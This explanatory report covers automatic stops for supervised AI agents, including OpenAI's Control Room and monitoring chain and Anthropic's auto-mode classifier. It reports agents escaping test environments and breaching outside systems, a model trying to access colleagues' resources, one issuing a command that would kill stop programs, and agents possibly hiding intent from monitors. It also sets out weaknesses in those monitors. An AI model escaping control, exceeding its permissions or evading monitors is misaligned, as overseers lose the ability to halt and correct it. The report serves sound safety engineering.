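# Automatic stops for AI systems under human supervision: how to halt on an alarm without moving the load elsewhere

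## What an automatic stop is and what it must do

An automatic stop is a mechanism that halts some or all of a system's actions when an alarm meets a set condition, without waiting for a person's order. Industry has used them for decades. A press halts when a hand breaks a beam of light, a nuclear reactor shuts down when its pressure or temperature leaves the permitted range, and a stock exchange suspends trading when prices fall too far in a day. In 2026 AI companies fitted similar stops to AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes these agents as systems that pursue complex goals over time, using outside tools, while people check on them only occasionally. Such an agent may write and run software, pay invoices or change customer records.

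The stop usually lasts until somebody has reviewed what the agent was doing. This gives people time, but somebody has to do the review, and somebody or something has to continue the halted task or manage without it. A pause may therefore remove a danger, or it may only shift the danger to the reviewers, bystanders or another system.

### Why AI companies built stops in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks reached the public internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’ after an AI escaped*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that OpenAI's agents also probed or hacked government websites in India, Australia, Canada and the United States during the year. Gulf News' *AI’s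 kill switch* notes that the July incident involved research models running with reduced safeguards, and that OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or the operation of its products.

A smaller case shows how little time a stop may have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Instead, the model followed the rules of a public contest and published the results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

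OpenAI relied first on staff to stop an activity and then on automated controls. In August, it described a rule that staff pause an activity after a severe alarm. In a letter to members of Congress dated 2 September, it named automatic shutdown as a goal, and in November it announced Control Room, a central service that lets a monitor end a research job. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike also developed kill switches or related controls.

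### The basic terms

A *monitor* is the person, program or model that watches a system and raises alarms. In OpenAI's research runs, for example, small classifiers read a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. An *alarm* is a signal, possibly mistaken, that the system may be doing or about to do something harmful. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's models, warns that a flag calls for a review but does not prove that the agent disobeyed anyone.

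An *automatic stop* connects the alarm to a cut-off. In the service OpenAI offers those developers, the monitor can block a flagged conversation, and further requests then return an error. For some of them, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop anything, because their software uses none of the methods by which OpenAI recognises a continuing conversation.

A *pause* is a stop that keeps the work in progress so that it can continue after review. The monitor on OpenAI's long-running internal model pauses the session and alerts the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. Stops in the developers' service are not pauses, because the service has no general way to resume a blocked conversation.

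A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm for as long as necessary. An agent that drafts letters to suppliers reaches a safe state as soon as it falls idle, because an unsent draft harms nobody. The robotaxis that halted in the streets of San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025 were not in a safe state, because they blocked traffic.

A *false stop*, which engineers call a spurious trip, is a stop when nothing was wrong. A monitor causes one if it halts an agent for deleting a folder that the user had asked it to delete. A *miss* is a harmful action that raised no alarm, or raised one that did not lead to a stop. OpenAI re-ran tasks in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with the new monitor, and the monitor missed an attempt by the model to get into other employees' computing resources. OpenAI judged this and the other misses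 to be low in severity.

*Load shifting* is the transfer of a stopped system's work or risk to other systems or to people, including bystanders. If a company's customer-service agent stops at midnight, the morning staff inherit the unanswered messages.

### Three things that people call a "kill switch"

Factories have long had kill switches, which The Indian Express (2026) describes as devices for shutting down a physical machine after an accident or malfunction. The term is used much more broadly for AI. *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, a newspaper article, uses it for any guardrail that could keep an agent from unwanted action. At least three different things are called kill switches.

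One kind of stop is an emergency button, which works only if someone notices the trouble in time and decides to press it. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) describes a commercial version that, according to the vendor, revokes a single agent's access, leaves other agents running and can be reversed. Bills before the US Congress would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a similar way to halt them.

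In an automatic stop, people choose the condition in advance and the mechanism acts when an alarm meets it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a fully automatic version, in which OpenAI's monitoring system sends the request that ends a job. The August rule was a hybrid, in which the alarm was automatic but people still had to carry out the pause.

The phrase can also mean permanently withdrawing a model for everyone who uses it. This is closer to what companies had in mind at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. CNET's *AI 'Kill Switch' Promised by Tech Heavyweights. What It Means for Safety* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Samsung were among those that made voluntary safety commitments there, including a promise to be able to shut down their AI systems in a catastrophe. OpenAI's decision to hold back its model GPT-6.1 Astra comes close to a withdrawal, but OpenAI's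 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents it as a delay until the model meets the company's safety standards. A withdrawn model is never restarted, so its users have to replace it permanently.

Some of the disagreement over whether a kill switch is feasible comes from confusing universal switches with local ones. Jason Rebholz, head of the security company Evoke Security, says in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that one is nearly impossible to build today, and compares it to shutting down the internet globally. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, in the newspaper article, thinks a switch could be trivially easy. Both can be right, because Rebholz means a universal switch and Vermeer means one for a single building or data centre. An automatic stop on one company's agents is local, so most of the objections to a universal switch do not apply to it.

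### The chain from alarm to restart

Six stages lie between a dangerous action and the safe resumption of work: detection, decision, cut-off, safe state, review and restart. Each depends on the ones before it. If each stage succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only about 74% of the time.

Detection fails most simply where no monitor is running. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run with tools. The July incident began in evaluations without active monitors for misaligned behaviour, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment,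 and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. If it is roughly right, better coverage alone would have left ample time to act.

A person or a rule must then decide whether the alarm warrants a stop. Under the August rule, a highest-priority alarm pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping when in doubt is a sensible default, but the decision still fails if it takes longer than the *time to harm*, the time from the start of a dangerous course of action until nobody can prevent the damage. OpenAI also allowed itself up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its system detected something worrying, so an hour could pass before a pause. That would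 have been quick enough in July, but far too slow for an agent about to wipe a database. The company's staff can move faster. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began the review three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

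The cut-off takes away the system's power to act. It can fail because a model is only one part of an agent. The rest is the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory. The law professor Thinh Nguyen explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness that loses one company's model can switch to another's. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the company's alerts include a field showing that a block has taken effect, but this does not confirm that the agent's work has ended, so developers must check their own records.

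Even a complete cut-off can leave things in an unsafe state. OpenAI's monitor for developers runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so an action may be complete before the alarm comes, and the stop does not undo it. Gulf News describes a hypothetical agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Halting the agent may not cancel the instruction, and staff must find out whether the money has gone. A stop fails to leave a safe state whenever it interrupts a job that is harmless only when finished or never begun.

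In a review, a person compares what the agent did with what it was meant to do. The reviewer may have too little information to do this. The reason given in an OpenAI alert can be blank, and at best it names a category of concern without a transcript. A developer who kept no logs can hardly tell a false stop from a justified one.

A restart fails if work resumes while the cause of the stop remains. Software often retries failed requests by default, and OpenAI tells developers not to let it retry a blocked task. OpenAI restarted its own work more slowly. After the July incident, it reviewed the halted research workloads one by one, and some resumed only after further changes. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that after the September incident, OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models and resumed it on 1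 October with the models cut off from the internet.

### An invented example

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often such stops are right. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not published how many jobs it has ended through Control Room or how many false alerts led to a stop. Invented figures can still show how these quantities are related.

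Suppose that a company's agents propose one million actions a day, and that ten of these would do harm. The monitor flags 89% of the harmful actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones. Each flag stops one task, and each review takes a person six minutes. An average day then looks like this:

| Invented example, per day | Flagged and stopped | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 8.9 | 1.1 | 10 |
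| Harmless actions | about 4,000 | about 995,990 | 999,990 |

The monitor wrongly flags only one harmless action in 250, but harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that only about one flag in 450 is correct. Reviewing the flags takes about 400 hours of work a day.

### Two errors and a third problem

The table shows both errors a stop can make. It lets through about one harmful action a day and halts harmless work about 4,000 times. With a given monitor, lowering the threshold for raising flags reduces the first error and increases the second. OpenAI's choice depends on what follows the flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company set its first layer of detectors to catch as many risks as possible and accepted some false alarms, which matter little when the next layer is another program. A false alarm that interrupts a person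 is more disruptive. The monitor on OpenAI's long-running model was deliberately cautious at first, and the company has kept adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

Even a correct stop can shift load elsewhere. Suppose one of the nine or so correct flags stops an agent that is paying suppliers and has picked up a forged account number. The stop blocks the payment to that account, but it also holds back two hundred genuine payments in the same task, which a clerk then has to make by hand before the banks close. If the clerk, in a hurry, pays a forged invoice that the agent would have rejected, the stop has prevented one loss but led to another.

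A stop may also burden some companies more than others. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt the work built on it, and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to be more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. These companies would need a narrower stop or someone ready to take over the work, since even a more accurate monitor would not prevent the disruption when an alarm is correct.

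## Which alarms should stop the system

On the morning of 1 August 2012, software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent staff 97 automated e-mails that named a fault in the firm's trading system. Nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the system began trading shares that no customer had ordered, making four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated. Its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), sets out what went wrong.

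Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once relied on a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. On 1 August, 212 ordinary customer orders activated Power Peg, and without its counter it kept sending orders.

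Knight had two warnings but had linked neither to a stop. The e-mails, which began at 8:01, contained the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw shares pile up in an account that had a limit of $2 million. The program they used to watch the account could not halt orders, raised no alerts, did not display the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group but none for the router.

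An alarm is a good trigger for an automatic stop if harmless operation hardly ever produces it. The error message in Knight's e-mails named a function that nobody had used for nine years, so it should never have appeared. A stop on every error message of that general type would have been less useful if such messages arrived on most mornings, because it would have halted trading just as often. The router's output was also clearly abnormal. It sent out millions of orders for the 212 it had received, and the SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the two. Most alarms about AI agents are less clear-cut, and for those a company has to weigh the risk of stopping needlessly against the risk of missing a real failure.

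### Weighing a false stop against a miss

Let *p* be the probability, once the alarm has come, that the system will do harm if it carries on. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false stop. Carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the stop is wasted whenever nothing was wrong. Stopping is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or, rearranged:

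*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*

The system should stop when the odds of harm exceed the cost of a false stop divided by the cost of a miss. If a false stop costs $10 in a reviewer's time and lost work, and a miss costs $1,000, the threshold is odds of 1 to 100. If a miss costs $1 million, the threshold falls to 1 to 100,000, and the system should stop even on alarms that are almost always wrong.

Knight's router handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so halting it on a false alarm would have been expensive. But with $460 million at stake, odds of only 1 to 100 that an alarm was real would have justified a stop costing up to $4.6 million.

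The formula omits the harm that a correct stop does, such as holding up genuine payments, and any damage that happens before the cut-off takes effect. Both must be subtracted from *M*. *F* is also not constant, since the four-thousandth false stop of the day does more harm than the first because it reaches reviewers who are already behind.

The two costs may also fall on different people. Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. A company that counts only its own losses will underestimate *M* and stop the system too rarely. It will also underestimate *F*, and stop too often, if it ignores the people who depend on the system's work.

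### Why most stops are false when harm is rare

The monitor in the invented example is quite good. It flags 89% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, so a flag is about 222 times as likely on a harmful action as on a harmless one. Even so, it makes about 4,000 false stops a day and roughly nine correct ones, so only about 0.2% of its stops are correct.

Most of the monitor's stops are false because harmful actions are so rare. With ten harmful actions in a million, the odds that an action is harmful are about 1 to 100,000 before any flag. A flag multiplies those odds by 222, to about 1 to 450. If harmful actions were a hundred times as common, the same monitor would make 890 correct stops a day, about 18% of its total. For half the stops to be correct at the original rate of harm, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one in 112,000 harmless actions.

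A monitor can be worth running even if few of its stops are correct. If it makes 450 false stops for each correct one, and each false stop costs $10, it pays for itself when the average harm prevented by a correct stop would cost more than about $4,500. Overwriting a scratch file costs far less than that, and deleting a customer database probably costs far more. The company might keep the monitor for databases and drop it for scratch files.

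Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, sorts actions in this way. In *auto mode*, a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) decides whether to approve actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier does not check file reads and searches, which change nothing, or edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo.

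If such exemptions removed 900,000 harmless actions and no harmful ones from the invented example, false stops would fall to about 400 a day, and one stop in 46 would be correct. The real gain would be smaller, because a good monitor seldom flags a file search anyway. An exemption that is too broad can also let harmful actions through unchecked, so auto mode suspends users' own rules that would let any command run.

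### Cheap monitors first, costly ones second

A thorough monitor makes fewer mistakes than a quick one but takes more resources to run. A staged system uses the quick monitor to check everything and the thorough one to check only what the quick one flags.

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured false stops on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

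| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the invented example of a million actions, the first stage would flag about 85,000 harmless actions, and the second would clear all but 4,000 of them. The second stage would also clear about one of the nine harmful actions that the first had caught. If the careful check takes ten times the resources of the quick one and runs only on flagged actions, the two stages together use fewer resources per action, on average, than two quick checks.

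The figures for misses are much less certain than those for false stops. The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 cases, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a better result from a larger test, in which the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The 89% in the invented example comes from this test and the 0.4% from the earlier one, and nobody has shown that a single version of the classifier achieves both rates on the same work. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those cases were real attempts by an agent that was trying to help.

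More information can improve a monitor without moving its threshold. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. But the announcement doesn't include a false-stop rate for the improved version, and a classifier that simply blocked more would also miss fewer attacks.

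OpenAI built a longer chain of checks in August 2026, beginning with the small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. NDTV Profit describes the later stages. A model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in isolation to test the evidence. For the most sensitive work, a final stage compares the agent's record with network logs before it alerts a person.

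The later stages of such a chain cannot correct the first detector's misses, because they receive only what it flags. OpenAI therefore also sends them a random 5% of the activity that its first detectors did not flag. A single unflagged harmful act will usually escape this sample, but if an agent repeats the act 20 times, there is about a 64% chance that the sample includes at least one instance. Activity from OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal use of Codex, its programming agent, skips the first detectors and goes straight to the model reviewer.

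OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it watches, though the share varies a lot between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out the total cost. OpenAI told journalists that it would not pass the cost on to customers.

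### Adding up evidence over time

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of triggering one, a session of 100 harmless actions has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, and a session of 500 has an 87% chance. If every alarm ended the session, few long tasks would finish.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on evidence that Anthropic's announcement gives for the classifier's usefulness. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, which uses auto mode, included at least one blocked action, but the classifier's mistakes alone would produce the same 10% if each session had just 26 harmless actions for it to check.

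Long tasks also give an agent more chances to do something unwanted, as OpenAI observed of its long-running model. Several slightly suspicious actions in a row may together be good evidence of trouble although none would justify a stop by itself. Factory inspectors have a standard method for such cases, called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which detects when a machine has begun to drift. It keeps a running total *S* and updates it after each observation:

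*S*(new) = the larger of 0 and *S*(old) + *x* − *k*

Here *x* is the latest suspicion score, and *k* is an allowance set between the average score of harmless behaviour and that of harmful behaviour. Scores above *k* raise the total, *S*, and scores below *k* lower it. The system stops when *S* exceeds a limit *h*.

Suppose that a monitor scores each action from 0 to 1, that harmless actions average 0.1 and harmful ones 0.5, and that the company sets *k* at 0.3 and *h* at 1. Six actions might then go like this:

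| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score *x* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Total *S* | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The sixth action triggers the stop. A rule that stopped the agent only when a single score exceeded 0.8 would have allowed all six actions. The total never falls below zero, so an agent cannot build up credit through hours of good behaviour to offset one bad act.

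The drawback of this method is delay. Once harmful behaviour begins, the total rises by about 0.2 per action, so the stop comes after five or six actions. A higher *h* reduces false stops but lengthens the delay. CUSUM therefore suits harm that builds up, such as a slow search for passwords, but is useless against a single command that wipes a database. An agent that keeps its average score just below *k* can also continue indefinitely without triggering a stop.

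Anthropic's auto mode uses a simpler counter. It blocks each flagged action separately, and the agent then looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the model and turns to the user. If the agent is running inside another program with no user present, auto mode ends the process.

With a 0.4% error rate and independent errors, a run of three wrong blocks would start at about one action in 16 million. The real rate must be higher, because an agent that retries a harmless action in slightly different words is likely to be wrongly blocked again. The limit of twenty blocks in total covers an agent that mixes harmful attempts with harmless actions and so never has three blocks in a row. This limit works like a CUSUM with *k* set to zero because the total never falls, so wrong blocks alone would reach it after about 5,000 harmless actions.

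The counter does nothing about harmful actions that the classifier fails to block. If each harmful attempt has a 17% chance of getting through, an agent that makes three in a row has a 43% chance of getting at least one through.

### Several monitors voting

A company can also run several monitors and stop the system only when enough of them agree. For example, three monitors could each have the error rates of the invented example and make their errors independently. If two of the three must agree, the probability of a false stop is 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³, where *q* is one monitor's false alarm rate of 0.4%. This gives about 48 false stops a day. The same formula gives the probability of a miss when *q* is one monitor's miss rate of 11%, because the vote fails when at least two monitors miss.

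| When the system stops | False stops per day | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor, working alone, flags | about 4,000 | 11% |
| Any one of three flags | about 12,000 | 0.1% |
| Two of three flag | about 48 | 3.4% |
| All three flag | about one every 16 days | 29.5% |

A two-out-of-three vote reduces both false stops and missed harm, which changing a single monitor's threshold cannot do. About one stop in six would be correct, instead of one in 450. Requiring all three monitors to agree nearly eliminates false stops but lets almost a third of the harm through. Auto mode's two stages work like a unanimous vote between two checks, so the second stage predictably added misses.

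These figures assume that the monitors' errors are independent. If a tenth of each monitor's errors have a cause that affects all three at once, the vote cannot remove 400 of the 4,000 daily false stops, because all three monitors make them together. The total then rises from 48 to about 440 a day. If half the errors have a shared cause, the vote leaves about 2,000 false stops a day and a miss rate of about 6%, so three monitors together still make about half as many errors as one.

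AI monitors probably share many causes of error. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Three copies of that classifier would very likely make the same mistake. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

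Monitors that rely on different evidence are less likely to fail together. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve a command. A second monitor might read the agent's reasoning instead. It could catch a bad plan whose individual steps look harmless, while the classifier could catch a harmful command from an agent that keeps signs of harm out of its reasoning.

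An agent that hides its intentions would defeat every monitor that reads its reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this risk and said the company had designed its training to reduce it. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI does not lower a model's reward when a monitor flags it during training, because a model that loses reward for visible misconduct may learn to hide it. This keeps the alarm useful, but the company gives up a chance to train the misconduct away.

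### Responses short of a full stop

An alarm too weak to justify stopping everything may still justify something milder. The cost rule applies to each response separately, because each has its own cost when the alarm is false. Suppose that a miss costs $50,000:

| Response | Invented cost if the alarm is false | Odds of harm that justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Log the action | $0.01 | 1 to 5,000,000 |
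| Warn the agent or its user | $0.10 | 1 to 500,000 |
| Block the one action | $0.50 | 1 to 100,000 |
| Pause the task | $10 | 1 to 5,000 |
| Stop every agent | $20,000 | 2 to 5 |

At odds of 1 to 450, the flags in the invented example justify blocking or pausing but are far from enough to justify stopping the whole fleet. The odds in the table also assume that the response prevents the harm. A log entry prevents nothing by itself, and neither does a warning that nobody heeds, as happened with Knight's e-mails. Blocking one action is enough if the agent then takes a safer route, but a pause is worth the extra disruption if the agent is likely to try the same thing by other means.

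Anthropic uses most of these grades. When a web page or file appears to contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, the agent receives a warning along with the text. The classifier blocks single actions, and the counter halts the session. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or passwords outside the company, regardless of the odds, so users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. That is reasonable where a leak cannot be undone and a false block delays the user by a minute.

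OpenAI told Congress that it wants its responses to depend on the severity of the behaviour, Digital Trends reports. An alert gets the highest priority when the monitors find that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. Some critical alerts can already pause the work automatically while the investigation continues, according to NDTV Profit. An agent has few harmless reasons to break out of its isolated environment, so the odds that such an alert involves harm should be far higher than 1 to 450.

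### When nobody can decide

When an alarm stays unresolved because the evidence is unclear or nobody is there to look at it, the system does whatever its designers chose as the default. Knight's default was to keep trading, and its staff tried to find the fault while the router was still running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers malfunction too. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

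Under OpenAI's August rule, the default for top-priority alarms is the opposite, and staff should pause unless they can clear the alarm within 30 minutes. Under the cost rule, this makes sense if a pause would do little damage compared with the harm it could prevent, as is usually true of a training run that can resume the next day. It would make less sense for a service people rely on from minute to minute.

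Under OpenAI's August rule, teams "are expected to pause the activity" if staff cannot clear an alarm in time. Nothing in the rule itself would halt the run if nobody answered the page. Press reports make the rule sound more automatic than it was; The Next Web, for example, writes that the run stops. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for all its work. Only alerts from the most advanced training can page someone at night. For most other work, alerts go out during office hours, and the company has switched off paging for internal use of Codex. It is building a safeguard that would automatically pause the work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

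How long such a deadline should be depends on how soon the harm would occur. If Knight had treated its first e-mail as a top-priority alarm under OpenAI's rule, staff would have had to disconnect the router within 30 minutes, by 8:31, almost an hour before the market opened. If the growing account had been the only alarm, the deadline would have been about ten o'clock. By then two thirds of the faulty trading would have been over, and about $300 million would have been lost if the losses mounted evenly.

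## What the stop cuts off, how fast and how widely

A circular saw's blade keeps spinning after the power is switched off. An electric brake can stop it sooner, but the brake needs power. Machine designers therefore have to decide whether a stop should cut the power at once, cut it after braking or leave it on. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into these three categories. It covers only machines, so the last column of the table below is an analogy.

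| Stop category | On a machine | For a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the moving parts goes off at once | The agent loses its process or its access to the model at once, whatever it is doing |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and then the power goes off | Software closes the current step and saves a record, and then the agent loses its access |
| 2 | The machine stops, but the power stays on | The agent takes no further steps but keeps its memory, files and permissions |

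A category 0 stop depends only on the cutoff itself, so it suits an agent that may be doing serious damage. Whatever the agent has already set in motion continues, just as a saw blade keeps spinning after its power is cut.

Category 1 ends the work more tidily but takes longer and relies on the brake. On some machines a timer cuts the power after a fixed delay, even if the brake has failed. A software agent needs a similar limit, and it should not control its own shutdown if the alarm was about its conduct. Ordinary software outside the model can save the record, and the agent's permissions can end after, say, 20 seconds whatever happens.

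The monitor that pauses OpenAI's long-running model performs a category 2 stop, because the session waits for the user and can then continue. This kind of stop is the easiest to resume from but also the weakest. IEC 60204-1 does not accept it as an emergency stop, because a fault can restart a machine that still has power. Similarly, an agent that keeps its passwords can restart with all its former permissions if a user clicks "continue" too soon.

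### Five places to stop an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, then the harness turns the plan into an action and feeds the result back to the model. A company can break this loop at several points, or leave it running and block its effects.

An agent that handles invoices shows the difference. In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), such an agent typically reads invoices, compares them with purchase orders, sends them for approval and triggers payment. It works through accounting software, e-mail and the bank's interface. Suppose it has also started a separate script (a small program) that uploads payment files, and has asked the bank to make one payment at six o'clock.

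| Where the stop acts | What it prevents | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| A single action, before it runs | The payment that fails the check | The agent, which may try another way |
| The agent's process | Further steps by the agent | The script and the six o'clock payment |
| The model's output | New decisions by the model | The harness, the script and the six o'clock payment |
| The agent's credentials and network | New contact with the bank and other outside systems | Work on the agent's own machine and the six o'clock payment |
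| The bank | Payments, including the one at six o'clock | The agent's work everywhere else |

Server software often restarts a program whose process has ended. If a stop ends the agent's process without also switching off the restart, the agent may be running again within seconds.

Withdrawing an agent's credentials (its passwords and digital keys) can take longer than expected to work, because some keys stay valid for a fixed period, often an hour, and the systems that accept them do not check whether the issuer has withdrawn them. Cutting the network connection works at once, even if the agent's keys are still valid. However, it may also cut off the monitor and the people who need to see what the agent has done, unless they have a separate connection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre covered cutting network and infrastructure links in guidance from August 2026.

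OpenAI now avoids part of this problem by cutting off internet access in advance. In its account of how it manages risk, OpenAI says that it trains its most advanced models with no live internet access, behind barriers that isolate the whole cluster of computers, and that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If the barriers hold, nobody has to cut an internet connection in time.

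Once an agent has sent a payment, only the bank can hold it. A company can ask the bank to do this only if it knows which outside systems its agent uses. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic task under EU law is to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, along with the people it affects. Staff could use the same list to see whom to call after a stop.

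Wherever the stop acts, the agent should not be able to interfere with it. Nannini and colleagues want the limits on an agent's permissions to sit outside the model, since an instruction in the prompt is only text that the model may fail to follow. A stop program on the same machine as the agent is also exposed. OpenAI reports that when its long-running model found that its commands had frozen, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out, but if it had worked, it would also have killed any stop program running with the same permissions.

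### How Control Room works

OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a stop that acts on the model's output. The company could have put it in the code of each research job, but, as Raj reports, that code is decentralised and changes often. The software that runs the models is more uniform, so one control there can cover many jobs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

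1. A researcher starts a job, such as a test or a training experiment. The job's code registers with Control Room, names an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run) and receives a job identifier.
2. When the job needs output from a model, it sends a request with this identifier to an inference engine, the system that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and the model then produces its output.
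4. If a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. The job's code keeps running and may send more requests, but the engine refuses them.

A job may use several models, and CIOL notes that the stop applies to all the models and engines working under the same identifier. The stop does not end the job's own code. If a model has already written a script and the job is running it, the script can continue without further output from the model.

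The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the engines keep recent permissions in a temporary store, or cache. There are so many requests that the engines reuse these permissions instead of checking with Control Room each time. A job can therefore keep receiving output until its last cached permission expires.

OpenAI has published only the maximum delay, but the typical delay can be roughly estimated by assuming that each engine has its own cache and that permissions last 35 seconds and expire at random times. A job on one engine would lose its model after 17.5 seconds on average. A job spread over nine engines would lose the last of them after about 31.5 seconds, so the largest jobs would usually take close to the maximum delay to stop.

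Shorter-lived permissions would speed up the stop but increase the traffic, since halving their life roughly doubles the number of checks. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room could do this by sending a cancellation to every engine as soon as a stop is ordered. A cancellation can get lost, so permissions that expire by themselves would still be a useful backup.

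If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. Designers wire emergency stop buttons on the same principle, so that a broken cable stops the machine. An intruder who disabled Control Room to keep one job running would therefore halt that job and all the others. But an ordinary fault in this one service can also halt harmless research.

Control Room can stop a model only if the engine running it checks with Control Room. According to CIOL, OpenAI continuously runs automated checks, some by AI agents, for unauthorised engines that could bypass the system. When OpenAI announced Control Room, the refusal of requests after a failure already applied to its most advanced research, and the company expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days. Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or the company's other public services, where OpenAI has separate ways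 to take a model offline.

The evidence that Control Room works comes from OpenAI. The company has not published the numbers of stops and false stops. It has also released no independent measurements of the system's speed under different conditions, CIOL reports, and no outside security assessment showing that it has closed every way around the system.

### Whether the stop comes in time

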